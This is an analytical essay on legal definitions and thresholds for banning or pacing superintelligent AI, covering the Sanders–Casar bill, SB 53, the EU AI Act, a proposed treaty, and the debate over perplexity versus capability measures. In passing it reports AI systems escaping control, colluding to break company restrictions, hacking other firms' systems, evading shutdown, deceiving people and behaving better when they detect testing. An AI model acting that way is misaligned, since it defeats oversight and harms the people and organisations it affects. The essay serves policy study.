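The change from "match" to "exceed" matters because AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most companies mean by AGI. The summary would therefore have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the day the summary came out. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording covered a product already on the market.

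Other changes also narrowed the ban. "Most" domains replaced a "broad range" of domains, which could be fewer than half. The words "can easily be modified" would have made a developer responsible for what somebody else might turn a model into. A system that spreads false rumours could arguably "undermine" a government without being nearly powerful enough to overthrow one.

Even the narrower wording doesn't settle which people to compare the AI with or how to count domains. Suppose a regulator tests a system in ten domains. It beats the average adult in eight, the typical professional in five and the best specialist in two. "Most" means at least six, so the system is illegal if the standard is the average adult, but legal if it is the professional or the specialist. Now suppose the regulator splits mathematics, one of the five domains where the system beats professionals, into three. The same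 system then beats professionals in seven of twelve domains and becomes illegal under the professional standard too.

The second half of the definition avoids this counting problem because it doesn't compare the system with people. A system that is very bad at most human work would still be illegal if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. But nobody can test for that ability directly, and the sponsors did not rely on the definition alone.

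### The precursor list

The Act also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this part could affect companies much sooner. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, gives the most detailed account of it. The bill defines such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and using the system only inside the company counts as deploying it. Schlangen's article, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from a Hong Kong news site, mention these abilities between them:

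- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- modifying its own functions
- evading commands to shut down
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans

These are much easier to test for than superintelligence. A laboratory can give a model a shutdown command and see what it does, or ask it to break into a computer set up for the test. Some are also more closely related to superintelligence than others. AI that does AI research could plausibly start Good's chain of machines designing better machines, while AI that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent is dangerous even if it never leads to anything smarter.

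The phrase "could lead to" is much harder to apply because it specifies no probability or time period. Better memory, skill at mathematics, or the ability to write software could each lead to superintelligence. The phrase has little effect if a court reads the six items as the complete definition, but if the court treats them only as examples, a prosecutor could argue for a seventh that no engineer had anticipated.

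A US federal statute with a similar structure lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. It named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any other crime that presented a serious potential risk of injury. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the added part as unconstitutionally vague, because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk and did not know how much risk was enough to qualify. The listed crimes did not clarify this, since burglary and arson are dangerous in different ways.

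The comparison is imperfect because the judges in *Johnson* had to imagine a typical case of each crime, whereas prosecutors under the Sanders–Casar bill would have a real system to examine. The Court saw no general problem with asking a jury how risky somebody's actual conduct was. But prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury about what the system's abilities might one day lead to, and researchers who have studied that question for decades disagree about it.

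### Would the ban cover existing models?

Schlangen's main criticism is that the sponsors have described today's models in terms that would make them illegal under the bill. In the 23 September announcement, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. In the same passage, they wrote that models can create viruses never seen before, which is close to a third ability on the list.

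Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling means AI "greatly" accelerates research. But the bill also covers AI that can "automate" research, and "greatly" does not modify "automate".

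This argument is weaker than it appears because a court would apply the text of the statute, and a press release is poor evidence of what the text means. "Automate the process" of AI research might mean doing all of it, from choosing the question to judging the result, in which case a model that runs experiments for a human researcher is legal. It might also mean doing some of the steps, in which case software that tunes a model's settings automatically, which researchers have used for years, might be illegal.

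Schlangen's argument is stronger for hacking. The sponsors wrote in the release of 3 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. If that is accurate, these systems have already done what the bill lists, and the argument doesn't depend on a fine reading of "automate". Read literally, "the capacity to deceive humans" might also cover every capable chatbot, since a chatbot that can play a bluffing game can mislead its opponent.

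The penalties make the uncertainty more serious. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and taking it anyway. That protects an engineer who had no idea that a model could attack other computers, but gives much less protection to one who knew what the model could do and could not tell whether the law covered it. HK01 reports that even employees who made no decisions could face a ten-year ban from working in the industry.

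### A mistake or the purpose?

A law can be both broad and clear. "No vehicles in the park" covers ambulances, whether the council that wrote it meant to include them or forgot about them. Similarly, the Act's sponsors may not have wanted it to cover everything it does.

They did want some of it. Casar said in the September announcement that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities such as developing biochemical weapons, and "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The sponsors listed what they saw as recent failures of control. They wrote that they had learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to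 stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind, and argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them.

Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that it was irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their leaders admit to losing control. Someone who believes this has little reason to exempt existing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the bill even though he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

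But the structure of the bill suggests that its sponsors did not want to outlaw every leading model. The bill would pause advanced AI, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training, and then set up a permit system. Neither would have much purpose if the precursor list already banned all such models permanently, and courts usually avoid reading one part of a statute so broadly that another part has no effect. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which implies that a company could repair a system and keep it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

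In one respect, the bill clearly goes further than its sponsors' explanation. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar described the bill's target as recursive self-improvement, which the article explains as models building better versions of themselves without human input. Casar's own phrase was "instead of humans". But the bill also bans AI that greatly accelerates research while humans remain in charge. A laboratory where 50 scientists use AI to do the work of 200 might break the law without doing what Casar described. Schlangen points out that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and is not defined.

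So the decision to ban certain abilities before superintelligence arrives looks deliberate, but "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate" look like loose drafting. The sponsors may soon have a chance to fix those phrases, because the bill was still in committee in November and lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who supports the bill, wants the new Congress to make a pause on advanced AI a priority on its first day. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. That bill would depend even more on a good definition of recursive self-improvement.

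In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes separates Ansari's demands into a temporary pause, a regulator and a permanent ban that only a new act of Congress could undo. The ban needs the most careful wording because lawmakers would have to assemble another majority to correct a mistake in it, whereas a pause that covers too many systems would eventually expire.

### Acting before the harm

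Katalina Hernández, who writes about AI law, has argued that a ban defined by an outcome cannot be enforced before the harm occurs. Suppose a statute forbids "AI that escapes human control", and an inspector visits a company that is about to train a new model. No violation has occurred, and the company's lawyers can truthfully say that nobody has proved the model will escape. If it does escape, the inspector will have proof of a violation, but too late to prevent the harm. Most criminal laws tolerate this delay because the threat of punishment deters people beforehand. A threat to prosecute after humanity has lost control deters nobody, since there may be no court left to hear the case.

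The Act defines superintelligence by what a system *can* do, so in principle it could apply before any harm occurs, but proving that ability is difficult. A ban on owning bombs works before one goes off because an expert can take a bomb apart and explain what it would do. Nobody can yet examine a model's parameters and establish that it could disempower humanity, so in practice the best evidence for that half of the definition might be a model's attempt to do it.

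One possible reply to Hernández is that the law can punish attempts. Attempted murder is a crime even if the victim is unharmed, and a company's announcement that it is building superintelligence would be much of the evidence of an attempt. This approach would work best at first, because companies would soon learn to describe their goals differently. A company could also reach superintelligence without intending to, by continuing to improve a useful product.

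Another reply is to make the developer prove that the system is safe. Drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it, so regulators can block an unsafe one before it reaches the market. After the pause, the Act would similarly require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public. A regulator could then refuse permission because the evidence was poor, without deciding whether the system was superintelligent. But someone would still have to decide which systems need approval and what counts as good enough evidence.

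The precursor list is a third way to act early, and it stops harmless systems along with dangerous ones. Suppose that 2 out of 100 new models could escape control, and that a test for precursors picks out both of them along with 40 that could not. Banning all 42 would prevent two escapes but lose 40 useful models, so it is worthwhile only if an escape is more than 20 times as bad as losing one useful model. Anyone who thinks an escape could kill everybody would readily accept that ban, even if the test were far less accurate.

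Opponents of the bill tend to focus on the 40. In a statement from ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, president Daniel Castro called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical discoveries and keep costs high for families. The calculation also assumes that a ban would prevent the two escapes. If a laboratory in another country builds the same models, the United States loses the benefits and still faces most of the danger. Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement, and the bill directs the government to seek such an agreement.

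Some people who take the danger seriously are also cautious about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with confronting superintelligence but wanted "a more measured approach". A prosecutor has to make these choices, whereas a campaign such as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence can postpone them.

According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a bill in the British parliament would also both prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK and "monitor and restrict" its precursors. It would begin moving Britain towards leading negotiations on an international agreement. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence because of the risk of human extinction, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent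 AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both countries' bills to fears that powerful systems are escaping human control.

Monitoring and restricting precursors is more flexible than banning them. A company whose model turns out to be good at AI research might have to report it, accept inspections or limit who uses it, depending on how serious the danger seems. A mistake about a borderline system would do less damage than under the American bill, which would make possessing that system illegal. But the flexible approach depends heavily on how firmly the regulator acts. The British bill is also unlikely to become law soon. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because they get so little parliamentary time.

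### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and many billions more later. In return it received rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, guided by the charter's description of it as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. This limit was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the control of a body with a duty to humanity rather than an investor.

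For a few years the vagueness did little harm because AGI seemed far off. As the models improved, the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power. Its board could have cut off the company's largest investor from its best technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI, and the definition was loose enough that the board could have defended such a declaration long before everyone agreed with it.

In December 2024 the technology news site *The Information* reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accountants can apply this test far more easily than "most economically valuable work", but it measures profit rather than capability. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising beside a mediocre chatbot, and a machine more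 capable than any person could lose money for years because it was expensive to run. The test makes sense mainly as a way to ensure that investors got their return before their rights ended.

In October 2025 the companies replaced the board's judgment with a requirement that a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. An expert panel settles who decides and takes the decision away from a party that would profit from one answer, though it doesn't make the term clearer.

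The companies went further in April 2026 by removing the trigger from the terms for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes. When Brockman suggested five months later that Astra might be AGI, the remark did not threaten the payments, as it could have under the original contract.

Companies can manage a broad term in a contract more easily than citizens can in a criminal law. Microsoft and OpenAI chose their term knowing it was uncertain, and could agree to replace it when it caused problems. An engineer facing 20 years in prison cannot renegotiate the law. A legislature could still borrow the idea of an independent panel, and the Act does give its new department a board of scientific advisers. The board would help engineers most if it ruled on a system before anyone could be prosecuted for building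 it.

### Calling all AI "super intelligence"

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams wrote that Trump seemed unaware that "super intelligence" already had a specific meaning in AI.

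An instruction like this cannot amend a statute. Where Congress has defined "artificial intelligence" in a law, that definition stays in force whatever officials call the technology in their letters. The instruction would not affect the Sanders–Casar bill either, because the bill defines superintelligence itself, and courts follow a statute's definition even when it differs from ordinary usage.

Documents that use "superintelligence" without defining it would cause trouble. A procurement notice for "super intelligence" might mean a program that sorts invoices. If Congress restricted "superintelligence" and left its meaning to common usage, a defendant could point to thousands of official documents that use the word for any AI. The Act also tells the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. If American diplomats followed the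 president's instruction, they would be asking other countries to ban something that US government documents describe as already in use in government offices.

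## Can measurable thresholds replace the broad terms?

A regulator who cannot tell whether a system is superintelligent can still find out how much computation was used to train it. Legislators in California and the European Union have written AI laws that use that number, and OpenAI proposed a different number in November 2026. With a numerical threshold, a jury doesn't have to decide what "most domains" means, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and a dangerous system can still fall on the permitted side of it.

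### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which say exactly what is required before anyone acts, from *standards*, which leave much of that to whoever judges the case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules cost more to write because legislators have to investigate the subject first. But courts can apply them cheaply, and drivers can learn what the law requires without paying a lawyer to predict how a judge will rule.

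Which costs less overall depends on how often people have to apply the law. If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply each time, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, the rule becomes cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

(*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a rule costs $20 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $400,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall from the 47th case onward. Traffic laws apply to millions of journeys a day, so a speed limit soon becomes cheaper than a standard. Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, which seems to favour a standard, but every decision people make with the law in mind counts as a case, and a large AI company makes many of those about each model. A stronger reason for a rule is that a standard's exact content is settled only after somebody has acted, which could be too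 late if the first violation does irreversible harm.

Kaplow also pointed out that a rule does not have to be crude. A limit of 55 is wrong for an ambulance and too generous on ice, but a longer rule could cover both. Proxy thresholds are crude because legislators choose a quantity that is cheap to check. Five invented models show what can go wrong when the quantity is training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic:

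| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | 3 × 10²⁶ | No |
| General assistant | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Hacking agent | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Translator | 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Spam filter | 10²³ | No |

A compute threshold of 10²⁶ covers the harmless forecaster and misses the hacking agent. Lowering it to 10²⁵ covers the agent, but also the translator. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ does best, but it still covers the forecaster, which used more compute than either dangerous model. To exclude the forecaster but keep both dangerous models, the legislature needs a second criterion, such as whether the model is general-purpose. The EU uses this criterion, which means it has to define "general-purpose".

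### Training compute

Compute is attractive to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and so can tell whether a model will cross a legal threshold before spending much money on it. For most language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens raises that to 2.4 × 10²⁶.

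The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But the developer can argue that a particular model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. The Act therefore combines a numerical rule with a broader standard, so most companies can rely on the number, and officials can look more closely at models it seems to misclassify.

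California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reports in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that the count includes compute used for later fine-tuning and modification. The law places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework every year. According to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, the law also requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release or modify a model above the threshold, give staff anonymous channels for raising concerns, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent.

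*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policies. It treats which companies the law should cover as a design choice that will affect California for years. Because SB 53 mainly collects evidence and does not stop anyone from building AI, it can tolerate some mistakes, such as requiring an unnecessary report from the developer of a harmless model.

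Missing a capable model is more serious, and a fixed threshold misses more of them as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to estimate how much of the improvement in leading models came from extra compute and how much from better software. Suppose better methods triple efficiency every year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ after *t* years, which is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A model with that capability would need reports in California now, but in just over two years, training one would take less compute than even the European threshold.

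Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is the threshold in SB 53. They included some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that some used far less. It also reports him saying that reliance on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still has to publish a framework under SB 53, but its later, better models may not need the transparency report if they used less compute.

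Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure is more than ten times too high for most of this year's Claude models. His concern about smaller developers is better founded, but a revenue condition like California's would address much of it, and developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe already face a 10²⁵ threshold.

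Lowering the threshold helps only temporarily. At a threefold gain per year, cutting it tenfold offsets about two years of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

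That suggests counting a company's compute as a whole instead of one run at a time. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so that a law or voluntary agreement could limit it. The easiest definition to apply would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a more complicated one that exempts safety research and serving customers outside the company, so that companies can still use compute for both. Because companies would relabel their work to escape the limit, they would rather count some harmless activities than miss ones that speed up progress, though they ignore activities that use little compute. If officials find the definition too hard to apply, they would drop some exemptions. Each exemption involves Kaplow's trade-off, because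 it makes the rule more accurate but gives officials more to argue about.

### A treaty with a lower line

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much harsher use of compute thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require the coalition's approval and supervision. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

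The ban would therefore begin at one hundredth of the compute at which California asks for a report. Scher and colleagues set the line this low mainly because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they consider a line that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Many models near the frontier in 2025 were also only slightly above 10²⁴, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would stop further progress but let everyone keep using existing models.

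Inspectors cannot see a training run directly, so the agreement also controls chips. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. That many chips would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision begins, in roughly a week, but would need roughly two years of continuous work to reach the banned level. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but would find it hard to break the ban without combining several clusters.

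More efficient training would weaken this design as well, and Scher and colleagues expect models at the banned level to become more capable, perhaps much more, before any such agreement takes effect. They therefore propose also restricting research into better training methods, as narrowly as possible. This brings back some of the difficulty that numbers were supposed to remove, because an inspector who can count chips would still have to judge whether a mathematician's paper on faster optimisation "advances toward" superintelligence.

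*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute. If frontier models need less compute than expected, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. The threat also depends on how each rule is designed. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls below SB 53's threshold but uses fifty times the compute at which Scher and colleagues would ban it. Their caution looks more justified after the disclosure than it did in 2025, but the safety margin will keep shrinking unless the research restrictions work.

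### Lists of dangerous abilities

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AGI is too poorly defined to guide policy, and that governments should instead track a few high-stakes abilities and base policy on those. Their examples are highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

The best reason to set a separate threshold for each ability is that AI does not improve evenly. A model could help somebody engineer a virus while still failing at ordinary office work, so a government that waited for AGI would act too late on the virus. The abilities also call for different responses. A government can find and repair weaknesses in important software to defend against cyberattacks, and it can check who orders synthetic DNA to guard against engineered viruses. Neither measure would do much about an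 AI laboratory whose models design their own successors.

A list also lets a legislature act on only the ability it fears most. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November 2026 would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. The precursor list in the Sanders–Casar bill also covers AI that automates AI research, along with five other abilities.

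But testing for a named ability such as "expert-level virology" requires a set of tasks, a group of experts and a pass mark. A model that answers written questions better than a virologist may still be little help to an amateur who can't keep cultures alive. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and OpenAI expects this problem to grow as models improve.

Tests also come late, because a full test needs a finished or nearly finished model. By then the company has already spent the money to develop the model, and thieves may be able to steal it. Compute is known earlier but is a weaker guide to what a model can do. The two measures work better together, with compute used to choose which models deserve expensive tests and the results used to decide what happens to those models. SB 53 does this to a limited extent. It uses a compute threshold to identify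 developers and separately defines the catastrophic risks they should look for, including death or serious injury to 50 or more people, damage above $1 billion, expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over the model.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposal uses a number that describes the model itself. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

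exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The average of −ln *p* is 1.39, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the average itself, called log-perplexity or *loss*, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

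Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to narrowing the choice from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. Pachocki argues that small improvements in prediction have repeatedly brought large new abilities that nobody had foreseen, and he expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, while log-perplexity has stayed informative for years. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, once the model has finished *pretraining*, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text.

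On 30 November OpenAI made the idea part of a wider plan in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past each one. OpenAI considers perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for the limits, and wants the test for passing the first limit to be based on how well people can monitor a model.

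The plan does not yet contain a threshold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. Pachocki suggested that developers might have to wait for a successor to today's monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning. But according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Even if the first half of the agreement specified a perplexity figure, the second half, "until we can monitor AI well enough", would still be a standard rather than a rule.

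Choosing the threshold would also be hard. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Knowing that mathematical ability improved dramatically at 0.76 does not show what will happen at 0.70. Losses also can't be compared directly between companies, because each company measures loss on its own data and may divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but this is not evidence that Claude predicts text better. Pachocki admits this problem and hopes that more openness will lead to a way of comparing models.

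Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet:

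| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Although a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, a safety limit has to assume that a model with a high loss is not, and a high loss is poor evidence for that.

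Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change the final phase of pretraining or add a second training goal without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose a model for its loss, so a worse figure wouldn't hurt sales. To lower its score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

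The third objection is that a cap on pretraining alone could make AI less safe by pushing companies towards smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score by any means. Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated tests, which found less misbehaviour in larger models that had gone through the same later training. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary and that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which is what worries OpenAI.

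The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already said that one weakness of perplexity is that it doesn't count gains made outside pretraining, and had asked for limits based on "other measurements" too. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a delay of some days before a company uses a new model to research more capable AI. Most of these checks need a model that has finished training. Loss is available sooner, so it seems more useful for deciding when to examine a model closely than for deciding when to stop.

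### Who may move the line?

Because efficiency gains make fixed thresholds outdated, who can revise a threshold may matter more than its initial value. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) treats definitions of AGI as something institutions need to govern. He proposes an audit to establish who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular answer, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. A definition from a company with a stake in the answer may be accurate, but it is less suitable as a public standard because people would have reason to distrust it.

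To show that the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychological profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so others might score the claim differently. But further tests of the same systems would not settle a disagreement about what to measure.

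He calls the ability to contest, certify and revise such categories under public accountability *definitional sovereignty*. A country without it has to accept thresholds that foreign companies or governments wrote for their own purposes. The thresholds above differ widely in this respect:

| Threshold | What happens beyond it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
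| SB 53: 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports | California's legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues: 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on training | An executive council that begins with the United States and China |
| OpenAI's perplexity limit: no level yet | A wait until safeguards are sufficient | Undecided |

Each arrangement has a weakness. The Commission can act faster than a legislature, which helps when efficiency triples in a year, but voters have less control over it. Scher and colleagues keep the number of parties small so that the coalition can respond quickly, which means other countries would be subject to a threshold they could not change. The expert panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract could confirm AGI, but the two companies could still change the consequences. Newsom's advisers want the state rather than companies to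 set baseline standards, but companies will still have to supply much of the information, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its training compute. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, so the company's advice in this case seems to run against its narrow interest, but officials cannot count on that in future cases.

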